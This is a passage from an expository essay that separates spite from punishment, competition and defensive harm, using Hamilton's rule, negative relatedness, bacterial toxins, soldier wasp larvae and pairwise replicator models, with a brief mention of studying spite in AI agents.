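# Distinguishing Spite from Punishment, Competition and Defensive Harm

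## What do biologists, economists and psychologists mean by spite?

In the broadest sense, an individual acts spitefully when it harms another and leaves itself worse off. Biologists study spite because natural selection ought to eliminate behaviour that leaves both individuals worse off. Economists study it because it contradicts the assumption that people look after their own interests, and psychologists because it suggests that some people want others to suffer. The three fields define spite differently, so researchers who look for it in AI agents have no agreed definition to work from.

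In a simple case, A gives up 1 unit, which could be a coin, a calorie or a point, and B loses 3 as a result. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) used this ratio in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*. Participants could give up as many as ten points to take three times that number from an anonymous partner. (The partner was a computer program, though participants believed otherwise.) Watson and colleagues took the ratio from earlier experiments on costly punishment, so researchers have used the same transaction to represent punishment in some experiments and spite in others.

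An onlooker who sees only what A and B lose cannot tell whether A is acting out of spite. Suppose both players begin with 10 units, and A gives up 1 to make B lose 3. If A simply likes to see B lose, most people would call that spite. If A did it to win a prize for whoever holds more, the act is competition. If A did it because B had stolen from A, it is punishment. If A did it because B was about to spend those 3 units on an attack, it is defence.

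*Adaptationist punishment in humans* similarly argues that if C, D and E benefit when A imposes costs on B, it does not follow that A meant to help them or that A's behaviour evolved for that purpose. A fox's paws leave tracks in the snow, but making tracks is not their function. The paper criticises calling punishment "altruistic" merely because it benefits a group. The same reasoning counts against calling an act "spiteful" merely because it leaves two parties worse off.

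### The biologists' table

Biologists classify social behaviour by its consequences, not its motives. The evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton classified social acts by whether they raise or lower the reproduction of the actor, who performs the act, and of the recipient, who is affected by it. The table below shows the four possible combinations, following West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), *Social semantics*.

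| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

Hamilton named selfishness and altruism in 1964 and spite in 1970. West and colleagues proposed "mutual benefit" for the remaining category, behaviour that benefits both actor and recipient, because biologists already used "cooperation" and "mutualism" in other senses.

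Gains and losses in this table are changes in fitness, meaning reproductive success. Patel, West and Biernaskie, in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, count only offspring that survive to adulthood. West and colleagues also require fitness to be measured over the actor's whole life and in absolute terms. An actor gains if it has more surviving young and loses if it has fewer, regardless of how well its neighbours do.

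Both rules change how acts are classified. Animals that take turns helping each other lose something each time they help, and biologists have long called this "reciprocal altruism". West and colleagues object that it isn't altruism, because the helper later recovers its loss and both animals end up better off. The same reasoning applies to harm. If A gives up 1 unit to drive B off a feeding ground, and raises more young there over the following years, then A's act is selfish, even though A lost by it at first. A's lead over B, 9 to 7, counts as a gain only if it eventually brings A more offspring.

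An animal can also pass on copies of its genes by affecting how well its relatives breed. Direct fitness comes from the actor's own offspring, and indirect fitness comes from the actor's effect on other individuals' offspring, weighted by its relatedness to those individuals. If an act leaves A with one fewer offspring but allows a relative, with a relatedness of one half, to raise four more, A's direct fitness falls by 1 and its indirect fitness rises by 2. Its inclusive fitness, the sum of the two, therefore rises by 1.

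Relatedness sounds like a matter of family trees, and family is usually where it comes from, but the quantity itself is a comparison. Patel and colleagues give the formula

$$R = \frac{Q - \bar{Q}}{1 - \bar{Q}}$$

where $Q$ is the probability that actor and recipient share identical genes and $\bar{Q}$ is the average of that probability across a reference population. Say the average is 0.2. A recipient at 0.6 then has a relatedness of 0.5 to the actor. A recipient at 0.2 has a relatedness of zero, however many genes the two have in common, because any random member of the population would match the actor equally well. A recipient at 0.1 comes out at −0.125. Negative relatedness means no more than that: the recipient is less similar to the actor than the average member of the reference group.

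The costs in the table are reductions in direct fitness. Hamiltonian spite, or "evolutionary spite", is behaviour that lowers the lifetime reproduction of both actor and victim. It can still spread the actor's genes if the actor's relatives benefit enough from the victim's loss. In that case Hamilton's rule, the condition for such a trait to spread, requires negative relatedness between actor and victim. A third party usually gains, so "everybody loses" is a misleading description of biological spite.

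### Three ways to count a cost

Other fields kept the table's categories but changed what they measure. The psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones, in *On Spite*, observes that biologists can measure harm objectively, as lost reproduction, while economists and psychologists tend to look at immediate personal costs. Economists and psychologists also differ from each other.

In experimental economics, the cost of spite is the money or points a player gives up within the game. The experimenter sets the payoffs, so everyone can agree on what each player lost, but the measure leaves out anything that happens after the game ends. Economists have not always required a cost. In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) gave people repeated chances to harm anonymous others at no cost to themselves, and the victims could not see it. Watson and colleagues complain that many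 "spite" experiments make harm costless in this way, contrary to the standard definition. McCarthy-Jones reports a similar split among definitions in psychology. On the strong definition, which David Marcus favours, a spiteful person harms another and is harmed in the process. Looser definitions require only that the person risk some harm or get no benefit.

The strong definition seems better for interpreting experiments. Somebody who destroys another player's money for free may be bored, or curious about what the button does. If they pay 1 unit to do it, then the other player's loss, or something that follows from it, was worth at least 1 unit to them. We can't tell which of the two they valued, but the payment rules out some of the more trivial explanations.

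Many psychologists define spite by the actor's motive. Martínez and Maner, for example, define spiteful behaviours as those aimed at harming another person while also bringing a cost to the self. In *A behavioral measure for spite*, Romanowich, Wilson and colleagues describe spite as harming someone at a personal cost, without mentioning the aim. Their experiment partly reintroduces motive, because participants could accept a smaller hypothetical reward to make someone they disliked lose out. The dislike makes it more plausible that participants wanted that person to lose out, but doesn't prove that they did.

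If the definition of spite includes motive, the cost also becomes hard to determine. McCarthy-Jones raises the case of a suicide bomber who expects a reward in the next life and compensation for their family in this one. The bomber has accepted a cost if it is measured in future offspring (leaving aside what the money does for the family), but perhaps not by their own reckoning.

### Evolutionary and psychological spite

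In 2010 the comparative psychologist Keith Jensen distinguished two kinds of spite, and Watson and colleagues build on this distinction. The first is evolutionary spite, which is spite in Hamilton's sense. The second, functional or psychological spite, leaves both parties worse off in the short term and may or may not raise the actor's fitness in the long term. In this second kind, harm is the goal and any benefit to the actor is secondary. Punishment differs because it uses harm as a means of changing what the target does next.

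Strictly defined, this second kind of spite, psychological spite, requires both that A gave something up and that A wanted B's loss for its own sake. An experimenter can observe the first but has to infer the second. Wanting another's loss as an end is malice, whether or not acting on it means giving anything up. A player who gleefully destroys a stranger's money at no cost to themselves shows malice, if the glee is real, but not psychological spite.

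Watson and colleagues illustrate the difference between ends and means with two experiments on monkeys and apes. Jensen, Call and Tomasello, in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, let captive chimpanzees knock food out of another chimpanzee's reach. They did so when the other had stolen the food from them, but not when they were merely worse off. In a separate experiment, capuchin monkeys removed a partner's food whenever the partner had more, however the partner had come by it. Watson and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees appeared to be punishing and the capuchins spiteful. The first reading is fairly secure, because the chimpanzees responded differently to the same outcome depending on how it had come about. The second is less secure, because a capuchin that minds having less than its partner might remove the food to close the gap, which would make the partner's loss a means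 rather than an end.

McCarthy-Jones notes that psychological spite can bring long-term benefits that the actor did not foresee, and in his phrase it then ages into selfishness. This is right if we classify the act by its outcome. If A gives up 1 unit to harm someone and eventually gets 5 back, the act was selfish harm, meaning harm that leaves the actor better off in absolute terms once all its effects are counted. But the later gain doesn't change what A wanted at the time. If A had foreseen the 5 units and given up the 1 unit to get them, the act would never have been psychological spite.

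### Mechanism and function

One act can be spite on one measure and something else on another, mostly because the measures are used to answer different questions. Biologists distinguish proximate explanations, which give the mechanism or motive that produces a behaviour now, from ultimate explanations, which give the reason the behaviour spread. West and colleagues illustrate the distinction with Niko Tinbergen's work on black-headed gulls, which carry broken eggshells out of their nests. The proximate explanation is that gulls tend to remove objects that are white or egg-coloured, frilly at the edge and feather-light. The ultimate explanation is that removing the shells makes predators flying overhead less likely to find the brood. The two explanations are compatible, and a gull doesn't need to know anything about predators to behave this way.

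The distinction between proximate and ultimate explanations also applies to harm. Experiments have found activity in the dorsal striatum, a reward-related part of the brain, when people punish those who do not cooperate. That people find punishment satisfying is a proximate explanation of why they punish, but West and colleagues point out that it leaves open why people evolved to find it satisfying. Calling an act Hamiltonian spite makes an ultimate claim about its consequences for reproduction, whereas calling it psychological spite makes a proximate claim about its motive. Either kind of spite can occur without the other, so evidence for one is not by itself evidence for the other.

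Biologists call some bacteria spiteful even though bacteria have no motives, so the word can refer only to the harm done to the actor and its victims. Many bacteria produce toxins that kill competing strains. As *Social evolution in micro-organisms and a Trojan horse approach to medical intervention* explains, the genes for such a toxin sit close to genes for immunity to it, so the toxin kills mainly non-relatives. Making the toxin harms the producing cell, but the cell's relatives take up the resources that the victims would have used. *Spite versus Cheats* (Inglis, Brown and Buckling, 2012) therefore calls a toxin-producing strain of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* "spiteful".

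Even there, the harm to the actor is uncertain. When Inglis and colleagues grew the toxin-producing strain by itself, it did not grow measurably more slowly than a mutant without the toxin gene. The harm may be real but small, or it may appear only in other conditions. Some *Escherichia coli* cells kill themselves by bursting to release their toxin. In *The Evolution of Mass Cell Suicide in Bacterial Warfare*, Granato and Foster (2020) found conditions in which about 85% of cells did so after exposure to a rival's toxin. But most cells that could not burst also died after the same exposure. A cell that is about to die has almost no offspring left to lose, so its suicide barely reduces its lifetime reproduction and is a poor example of Hamiltonian spite.

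For the opposite case, suppose A hates B and gives up 1 unit purely for the pleasure of seeing B lose 3. Other people hear about it and stop trying to bully A, who ends up richer and with more surviving children than if A had left B alone. A's motive was spiteful, but the act counts as selfish in Hamilton's table because A benefited from it and B was harmed.

Something like this may happen in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing. *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* reports that two reward-related brain regions were larger in "spiteful punishers" than in altruistic ones. The paper interprets this to mean that spiteful punishers look forward to the other player's suffering. It also suggests that rejecting offers may be part of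 a contest over rank, in which a reputation for hitting back deters people who would impose a lower status. However, the size of a brain region does not show what a person enjoyed, and the paper presents the link to rank only as a possibility. The broader idea that spiteful punishment can improve the punisher's relative position has more support. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, reviewed evidence from laboratories and everyday settings and argued that apparently spiteful punishment often lets the punisher draw level with the target or move ahead.

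An observer would need to know four things besides A's loss of 1 unit and B's loss of 3. The first is who gains (A, A's relatives, a bystander or nobody) and over how long a period. The second is what B had done beforehand, since harm that looks unprovoked may be a penalty for theft. The third is what A expected, because harm that heads off an attack is defensive only if A saw the attack coming. The fourth, and the hardest to establish, is whether A wanted the harm for its own sake. One way to test this is to offer A everything that B's loss would bring, such as the prize, the safety or the better treatment, while B keeps the 3 units, and see whether A still gives up the 1 unit to harm B.

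## When is a harmful act spiteful in evolution, and when is it selfish?

Hamilton's table classes a harmful act as selfish if it leaves the actor with more surviving offspring and spiteful if it leaves the actor with fewer, which can be hard to work out. When A harms B, B's young stop competing for food and space, and A's young may get some of what B's young would have used. This gain can be larger than what A lost by harming B. Biologists disagreed for decades over whether harm in small populations was spiteful, largely because they counted this gain at different points in their calculations.

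### Hamilton's rule for harm

Hamilton's rule gives the condition for a gene behind a social act to spread:

$$-C + RB > 0$$

$C$ is the cost to the actor in surviving offspring, $B$ is the change in the recipient's surviving offspring, and $R$ is the relatedness between them. (This $B$ is not B the victim.) A spiteful act harms both sides, so $C$ is positive and $B$ is negative. $RB - C$ can then be above zero only if $R$ is also negative, which makes $RB$ positive.

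If A's harmful act lowers A's fitness by 1 and B's by 3, selection favors it only if $-1 - 3R > 0$, so their relatedness, $R$, must be below −1/3. When $R$ is zero, the net effect on the gene is −1. When $R$ is one half, it is −2.5, because B is more likely than average to carry the gene too.

Harming a negatively related individual can help a gene spread because places in the next generation are limited. If A's act leaves B with fewer young, other individuals' young take the vacant places. The gene becomes more common if those young are sufficiently more likely to carry it than B's would have been, even though A and B have both lost offspring.

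Merely avoiding relatives produces very little negative relatedness. Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001) point out in *Spite* that non-relatives usually make up most of a population, so they are almost as similar to the actor as the average member is. If the average member shares A's gene with probability 0.02 and B does not share it, A's relatedness to B is about −0.02. Selection would then favour A harming B only if A lost less than about a fiftieth of the fitness that B lost.

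Relatedness can be far more negative if the actor can detect the gene itself. Biologists call a gene that lets its carriers recognise each other a "green beard", after a thought experiment in which the carriers all have one. A victim without the gene has a relatedness of −0.25 to a carrier when a fifth of the population carries it, and −4 when four fifths do. If A loses 1 and B loses 3, the condition that Foster and colleagues give is met only when more than a quarter of the population carries the gene, so a gene of this kind would have trouble spreading while it was rare. Their candidate is a gene in the red fire ant, whose worker carriers kill queens that lack it. The workers are sterile, so they lose no offspring by killing, and the threshold falls to zero.

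Local competition has a similar effect. Gardner and West (2004), in *Spite and the scale of competition*, argued that it makes the conditions for spite less restrictive than biologists had assumed. Krupp and Maciejewski (2022), in *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice*, compare two cases that differ only in who takes the places that the actor and victim leave empty. In both, the victim is unrelated to the actor. If the actor's neighbours share its gene with probability 0.8, selection favours harm even when the actor loses up to four times as much as the victim. If they share it with probability 0.2, the actor's loss must be less than a quarter of the victim's.

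### Actor, victims and bystanders

Patel and colleagues rebuilt the rule for harm by dividing the population into three groups that do not overlap. These are the actor, the "primary recipients" whom it harms, and the "secondary recipients", bystanders who escape the harm and benefit from weaker competition. Let $-C$ be the total effect on the actor's surviving offspring, $B_1$ the total effect on the victims' and $B_2$ the total effect on the bystanders'. Since resources can support only so many young, whatever one group loses another gains:

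$$-C + B_1 + B_2 = 0$$

The gene can still gain or lose overall, because the three groups carry it at different rates. Let $Q_1$ be the probability that the actor and a victim share identical genes, and $Q_2$ the same probability for the actor and a bystander. The actor shares its genes with itself for certain, so its own loss counts in full. The gene spreads when

$$-C + B_1Q_1 + B_2Q_2 > 0$$

From the first equation, $B_2 = C - B_1$. Substituting this and dividing by $1 - Q_2$ gives

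$$-C + \frac{Q_1 - Q_2}{1 - Q_2}B_1 > 0$$

This is Hamilton's rule with the bystanders as the reference group for relatedness. The fraction is negative only if $Q_1$ is smaller than $Q_2$, that is, if the victims are less similar to the actor than the bystanders are.

If the actor harms others at random, its victims are on average as similar to it as the bystanders are, so $Q_1 = Q_2$ and relatedness is zero. The victims' losses then drop out of the rule, leaving $-C > 0$. Because $-C$ includes all of the act's effects on the actor's own fitness, random harm can spread only if the actor gains directly. It can therefore evolve as selfishness but not as spite.

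The derivation assumes weak selection and additive gene effects. It applies to a whole population of constant size, or to a smaller group whose members compete only with one another, such as larvae feeding inside the same host.

### A and B in groups of different sizes

Suppose A and B belong to a group of $N$ members that can raise a fixed number of young between them. A harms B, and as a result A loses 1 young and B loses 3. This makes room for 4 other young, which all $N$ members share equally, including A and B, so each member gets back $4/N$. The table gives the result for three group sizes.

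| Group size | A | B | Each bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1/3 | −5/3 | +4/3 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 | +1 |
| 10 | −0.6 | −2.6 | +0.4 |

In a group of three, A gets back more than it paid, so the harm is selfish. A doesn't need to pick its victim, and the one bystander does better out of the harm than A does. In a group of four A breaks even, and in any larger group it loses. (A finishes 2 units ahead of B in every row, but harm that brings only a lead of that kind is weak spite, a separate matter.)

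Suppose A harms B in a group of ten. A is 0.6 worse off, B is 2.6 worse off, and the eight bystanders gain 3.2 between them. If A chose B at random, a gene for this behaviour would decline. If B shares no genes with A, the gene loses 0.6 through A and gains $3.2 \times Q_2$ through the bystanders, where $Q_2$ is the probability that a bystander shares A's gene. The gene therefore spreads when $Q_2$ is above 0.1875. The harm is then spiteful, since A loses offspring and the gene spreads through the bystanders. If B shares A's gene with probability 0.1, $Q_2$ has to be above about 0.27.

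The same act, with the same immediate costs, is thus selfish in a group of three and potentially spiteful in a group of ten.

### Why small populations seemed to favour spite

Hamilton suggested in 1970 that relatedness could be measured against the whole population, with the actor included. The actor is identical to itself, so including it raises the average, and everyone else then falls below that average. If all the others are equally similar to the actor, its relatedness to each of them is

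$$R = -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

Relatedness is −1/9 in a population of ten and −1/2 in a population of three. It becomes more negative as the population gets smaller, and the actor seems to be negatively related to everybody. Several later papers concluded that spite aimed at no one in particular could evolve if the population was small enough.

In the group of three, A gives up 1 and B loses 3. Multiplying B's loss by a relatedness of −1/2 gives +1.5, and subtracting A's loss leaves +0.5, so under the rule the gene spreads. The table shows that A gains a third of a unit in its own offspring, so the act is selfish. It looks spiteful in the calculation because A seems to recover its loss through negative relatedness.

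Patel and colleagues traced the mistake to counting the actor among the bystanders. The term that looks like an indirect benefit is really A's own share of the weaker competition. They rearranged the rule to make this visible:

$$-c + \frac{1}{N}b_2 > 0$$

The lowercase letters belong to the older way of counting, in which $c$ is only what A loses at the outset and $b_2$ is the whole benefit of reduced competition, including A's share. For the group of three this gives $-1 + 4/3 = 1/3$, as in the table. (The earlier figure of 0.5 is on a different scale, but only the sign matters.) Both ways of counting break even at four members and always agree on whether the gene spreads, so the error affects only whether the act is labelled spiteful or selfish.

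The best-known case is the "super-territory". Verner proposed in 1977 that animals might hold more land than they need in order to keep others from breeding, and two years later Knowlton and Parker modelled the idea as indiscriminate spite. Patel and colleagues reanalysed that model, in which individuals compete for territory within several local groups. Holding a larger territory reduces the number of young an individual produces. It also takes land from group mates, so they produce fewer young too, and all the remaining offspring face less competition for territories in the next generation.

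Selection in this model leads to a territory size of

$$z^* = \frac{1}{aN}$$

where $a$ is the cost in young of each extra unit of land and $N$ is the size of the whole population. With $a$ at 0.05, a population of ten settles at 2 units each and a population of a hundred at 0.2. Parker and Knowlton had reached the same formula, so the dispute was never about how much land the animals would take.

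Patel and colleagues classified taking extra land as selfish because the victims belong to the actor's own group. Group mates are always at least as similar to the actor as outsiders are, so relatedness to the victims is never negative. It is positive if many young stay where they were born, which ought to favour restraint, but those young then compete mainly with each other, and the two effects cancel exactly. This leaves only the direct benefit to the actor, whose own offspring face fewer competitors. The behaviour has a reputation for spite because it always looks harmful to the actor if a biologist counts only the initial loss of young.

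### Spite without choosing a victim

Patel and colleagues concluded that spite requires kin discrimination, meaning that the actor directs harm at those less related to it. Their algebra requires a slightly weaker condition, that the harm falls on individuals less similar to the actor than those who benefit, however that comes about.

Mullon, Peña and Lehmann (2024), in *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*, found that this can happen without the actor discriminating. Individuals in their model can give up some fitness to release a lasting substance, such as a toxin, that gradually decays. Both the substance and the actors' descendants move between patches of habitat. Selection favours releasing the toxin if it tends to end up where the actor's descendants are scarcer than average, which can happen when young settle near home and the toxin drifts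 a long way.

Mullon and colleagues simulated 169 patches of 50 individuals each. Young that left home moved about 1.5 patches on average, while the toxin moved about 8, and poisoning evolved even though it reduced the poisoner's own fitness. Every adult died before its toxin affected anyone, so no adult could have benefited from the harm it caused. When both the young and the released substance moved very little, individuals instead evolved to improve the environment at the expense of their own fitness.

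This theoretical result depends on the harm lasting and travelling. It doesn't support explaining super-territories as spite, because their owners harm their immediate neighbours. But it does mean that the claim "spite requires kin discrimination" is too strong, unless harm that happens to drift to less related strangers counts as discrimination.

### Should the return to the actor count?

In the example, A loses 1 and recovers 4/3. Krupp (2013), in *How to distinguish altruism from spite (and why we should bother)*, would ignore that recovery when classifying the act. Krupp separates primary effects, which are the direct consequences for the actor and those it acts on, from the secondary effects that follow when competition changes. A's primary effects are −1 on itself and −3 on B, so Krupp would call the act spite in a group of any size. Larger territories would also count as spiteful.

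The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases toxins, as well as molecules that collect iron, which its neighbours can use. In a population of fixed size, both products leave some individuals with more offspring and others with fewer. We can't tell which trait helps and which harms by adding up all the effects on everyone else. We can tell from the primary effects, which Krupp argues the traits evolved to produce. Iron-collecting molecules do best when competition is widespread and neighbours are closely related, whereas toxins do best when competition is local and relatedness is intermediate.

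This is a good reason for using primary effects to tell help from harm, but a weaker one for using them to tell spite from selfishness. Patel and colleagues already distinguish victims from bystanders, so they can recognise a toxin as harmful. They then ask whether the actor gains or loses in total, because this determines how the gene spreads. A gene for selfish harm can spread whoever the victims are, while a gene for spite can spread only if the victims are less related to the actor than the beneficiaries are. A biologist can test for this difference by looking at which individuals the animals attack.

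Primary and total effects can differ in sign. In the group of three, A's primary effect is −1 and its total effect is +1/3, which is the kind of case in dispute. Krupp considered the choice between the two measures minor, arguing that their signs agree and that primary effects are easier to measure. The second point is a real advantage, since a researcher can count the eggs an animal loses in a fight much more easily than its surviving young over a lifetime. Krupp's later paper with Maciejewski defines spite by its effects on lifetime fitness, which is closer to the definition that Patel and colleagues use.

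### Hamiltonian and Wilsonian spite

In 1975 the biologist E. O. Wilson wrote that spite could evolve if it allowed a relative of the actor to prosper enough to make up for the losses. Foster and colleagues treat this "Wilsonian spite" as a second mechanism alongside Hamilton's. The gene benefits in Hamilton's version because the victim is negatively related to the actor, whereas in Wilson's it benefits because a related third party gains from the harm, even if the victim is not negatively related.

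Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter (2006), in *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism*, argue that the two versions describe a single process. When gains and losses sum to zero, we can write the rule using either the victims or the bystanders, since the effect on one group fixes the effect on the other. For the group of ten, with B sharing no genes with A, the two conditions are:

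$$\text{Hamilton: } 2.6 \times \frac{Q_2}{1-Q_2} > 0.6 \qquad \text{Wilson: } 3.2 \times Q_2 > 0.6$$

Both hold when $Q_2$ is above 0.1875. A's act is spiteful towards B and altruistic towards the bystanders, and the two descriptions include the same causes.

The two versions can still look different if we measure relatedness on the wrong scale. Suppose the ten members compete only with each other but belong to a much larger population. B shares A's gene with probability 0.2, the bystanders share it with probability 0.5, and the larger population averages 0.1. B's relatedness to A is about +0.11 when measured against the larger population, so the harmful behaviour, which still spreads, looks Wilsonian, as if A were harming a relative to help closer ones. But the bystanders are the ones who take B's places. Measured against them, B's relatedness is −0.6 and the same harm looks Hamiltonian.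 This fits Gardner and West's point that separating the two forms requires allowing for the scale of competition.

Lehmann and colleagues also modelled how harm can change from selfish to spiteful as migration increases. In their model, young animals can tell those born locally from immigrants, and harm only the immigrants. When few young migrate, much of the benefit from reduced competition goes to the harmful animal's own family. As more migrate, less of it does, until the harmful animal's parent loses offspring overall and the gene for harming spreads only through other relatives nearby. In one of their examples, each group has five breeding adults and the cost of harming is 15% of the damage done. By their formulas, the harm is selfish if fewer than about 19% of young migrate and spiteful between about 19% and 35%. Above about 35%, selection doesn't favour it. The young behave the same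 way at every migration rate, so whether the harm is selfish or spiteful depends as much on the population as on the behaviour.

### Sterile soldiers

Convincing examples of Hamiltonian spite in nature are scarce. Watson and colleagues say this is partly because a later benefit to the actor is hard to rule out. Sterile animals avoid this problem because they can't benefit through later offspring.

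The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* commonly lays one male and one female egg inside the egg of a moth or butterfly. Each wasp egg divides into many genetically identical larvae, which feed on the growing caterpillar. Some larvae become soldiers, which give up their own reproduction and kill competitors, including larvae of the opposite sex from the same brood. This leaves more food for the soldiers' identical siblings. Gardner, Hardy and colleagues (2007), in *Spiteful Soldiers and Sex Ratio Conflict in Polyembryonic Parasitoid Wasps*, modelled this behaviour and found that producing soldiers can qualify as spite. They concede that the choice of term is partly semantic and that altruism is also a valid description. Lehmann and colleagues instead treat the whole line of identical larvae as the actor, and they classify the harm as selfish because the line gains from the killing.

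If the soldiers are spiteful, they should attack less related larvae more often. Earlier experiments found this, but Dunn, Dunn and colleagues found the reverse in *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp* (2014). In 244 one-hour trials, they put single soldiers with embryo masses of the opposite sex, and soldiers of both sexes were more likely to bite closer relatives. These soldiers were a large, late-emerging type that normally attacks other species, so the preference may be a side effect of how they recognise those enemies. Still, the result weakens the claim that soldiers of this wasp direct harm at less related larvae.

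The killing may help even the victims pass on more copies of their genes. *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive* estimates that killing about 94–98% of the males in a mixed brood is best for both the female soldiers and the dead males, because the males' identical brothers then reproduce more. The killing would still be spiteful in Hamilton's table, which counts the victim's own offspring, because a dead larva has none.

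## Is harming a rival to get ahead of it spite or competition?

When A gives up 1 unit to make B lose 3, A gains 2 units relative to B. If that relative gain brings A no further benefit, the harm is weak spite, which improves the actor's standing relative to the victim but brings no absolute gain.

Some biologists use the term "weak spite" differently. Foster and colleagues, following Hamilton in 1971 and Gadagkar in 1993, call spite "weak" when it doesn't lower the actor's own reproduction and "strong" when it does. Here the term always has its relative sense, in which the harm puts the actor ahead of the victim. Both definitions cover the case where A destroys 3 of B's units without losing any, since A ends up 3 ahead. They differ when A also loses something. If A gives up 1 unit to destroy 3 of B's, the spite is weak only in the relative sense. If A gives up 3 to destroy 1, it is weak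 in neither sense, because A falls behind.

Many animals with a reputation for spite seem to be competing. Vervet monkeys destroy their competitors' food, and mountain sheep harass injured rivals. Foster and colleagues class both as selfish, because the energy these animals spend probably brings them a competitive gain. Hamilton took the same view of male bowerbirds that wreck each other's bowers. These judgements assume that getting ahead of a rival leads to more offspring, and whether it does depends on how selection works.

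### When selection compares pairs

The replicator equation is a standard model of selection in which a type becomes more common if it has a higher payoff than the population average. Suppose a population contains harmers, who give up 1 unit to make whoever they meet lose 3, and peaceful individuals, who do nothing. Everyone starts each encounter with 10 units. The table shows how many units the individual on the left ends up with.

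| | Meets a harmer | Meets a peaceful individual |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmer** | 6 | 9 |
| **Peaceful individual** | 7 | 10 |

A harmer earns 1 less than a peaceful individual would, no matter whom it meets. Under the standard equation, harmers therefore die out, no matter how common they were at the start.

Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, changed the comparison. In their version two individuals meet, and the one with the lower payoff may switch to the other's type, with a probability proportional to the gap between them. How well either has done against the rest of the population makes no difference. The two equations are

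$$\text{Standard: } \dot{x}_i = x_i\Big(\sum_j x_j a_{ij} - \bar{a}\Big) \qquad \text{Pairwise: } \dot{x}_i = x_i \sum_j x_j (a_{ij} - a_{ji})$$

where $x_i$ is the share of type $i$ in the population, $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate at which that share changes, $a_{ij}$ is the payoff to type $i$ when it meets type $j$, and $\bar{a}$ is the average payoff.

When two harmers meet, neither finishes ahead and neither changes its behavior. When a harmer meets a peaceful individual, the harmer finishes with 9 units and the peaceful one with 7, and the peaceful one may then switch to harming. Harming spreads until everyone does it, and each individual then gets 6 units from an encounter instead of 10.

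Selection could also combine the two comparisons. Let $\beta$ be the weight on the pairwise one, from 0 to 1. If $G$ is the payoff table and $G^T$ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so that it lists the opponent's payoffs, then Morgan and Steiglitz's mixed version is the standard equation applied to $G - \beta G^T$. A harmer's advantage over a peaceful individual becomes

$$-1 + 3\beta$$

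which is positive when $\beta$ is above 1/3. In general, harm of this kind spreads when $\beta$ exceeds the ratio of its cost to the damage it does.

Morgan and Steiglitz expect $\beta$ to be small in nature. At 0.05, harming a rival would be worthwhile only if the rival lost more than twenty times as much as the attacker. A small $\beta$ matters more where aggression is already sometimes beneficial, as in the Hawk–Dove game, where two doves share a resource, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight and risk injury. Morgan and Steiglitz simulated 1,000 animals, with the loss from a fight set at one and a half times the value of the resource. The number of hawks settled at 667 when $\beta$ was 0 and at 815 when it was 0.1, and every animal became a hawk when it was 0.2.

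Competition within small groups has the same effect. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (Karev, 2024) describes a model by Hilbe in which individuals interact and reproduce in random groups of $N$. The model's payoffs are, up to a constant factor, $G - \beta G^T$ with $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. Doing harm leaves A no better or worse off when $N$ is 4, the same group size at which weaker competition made up for A's loss.

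Morgan and Steiglitz conclude that spite in Hamilton's sense can evolve. They are referring to his informal question of whether an animal would ever harm itself in order to harm another more. Their harmers do this by lowering their own payoffs to lower a rival's further. But if the payoffs are food and the types are inherited, a harmer that beats its rival leaves more descendants than if it had done no harm, which makes its act selfish. Weak spite describes effects on payoffs, and the rule of selection determines whether the actor gains or loses offspring.

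A player who sacrifices profit to get ahead of a rival may not appear to be harming anyone. In Tullock's model of rent-seeking, players who spend more money are more likely to win a prize. *Is Stupidity Strength?* (srconstantin, 2019) explains that populations that spend the equilibrium amount, from which no player can gain by deviating, lose out to populations that spend more at their own expense. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100, and each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. In equilibrium, each spends 25 and expects a profit of 25. If A spends 50 instead, an onlooker sees only a higher bid, but A's expected profit falls to about 16.7 and B's falls to about 8.3. A has given up about 8.3 to reduce B's expected profit by about 16.7.

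### The prize, the lead and the loss

The rule of selection can explain why harm spreads, but not what the individual doing it wants. Imagine three agents who each pay 1 to make B lose 3:

- The prize-seeker harms B because whoever holds more at the end wins 5 units. It could be a salesperson chasing a bonus, or an AI agent whose developers keep only the top scorers.
- The lead-seeker wants to be ahead of B, whether or not there is a prize.
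- The ill-wisher wants B to lose.

The prize-seeker ends with 14 units instead of 10, so its act is selfish harm. The lead-seeker's act is weak spite with a competitive motive, because it harms B only to get ahead. Only the ill-wisher shows malice, and because it also takes a loss itself, its act is psychological spite.

Economists often describe the last two with one formula. They speak of "antisocial preferences", which Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes as a willingness to make others worse off even at a cost to oneself. A simple way to model such preferences is to give the other player's payoff a negative weight:

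$$U_A = \pi_A - \beta\pi_B$$

Here $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the two players' payoffs, and $U_A$ is how much A likes the result. Harming B changes $U_A$ by $-1 + 3\beta$, so A does it when $\beta$ is above 1/3. The mixed replicator equation has the same formula, so it gives the same threshold. If players can instead pay $1 to destroy $5 of a partner's money, the threshold is 1/5.

The match means that pairwise selection could produce individuals who behave as if they disliked others' gains. It doesn't mean that they do dislike them. The formula doesn't separate the lead-seeker from the ill-wisher either, since it can be rewritten as

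$$U_A = (1-\beta)\pi_A + \beta(\pi_A - \pi_B)$$

which describes someone who cares partly about their own payoff and partly about their lead.

An experimenter can separate the prize-seeker from the other two by drawing lots for the prize instead of awarding it by rank. The prize-seeker would have no reason to harm B and should stop, while the other two should continue. Raising the price of harming B can then separate the lead-seeker from the ill-wisher.

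| | Prize for the leader, pay 1 to take 3 | No prize for the leader, pay 1 to take 3 | No prize for the leader, pay 3 to take 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prize-seeker** | Harms | Stops | Stops |
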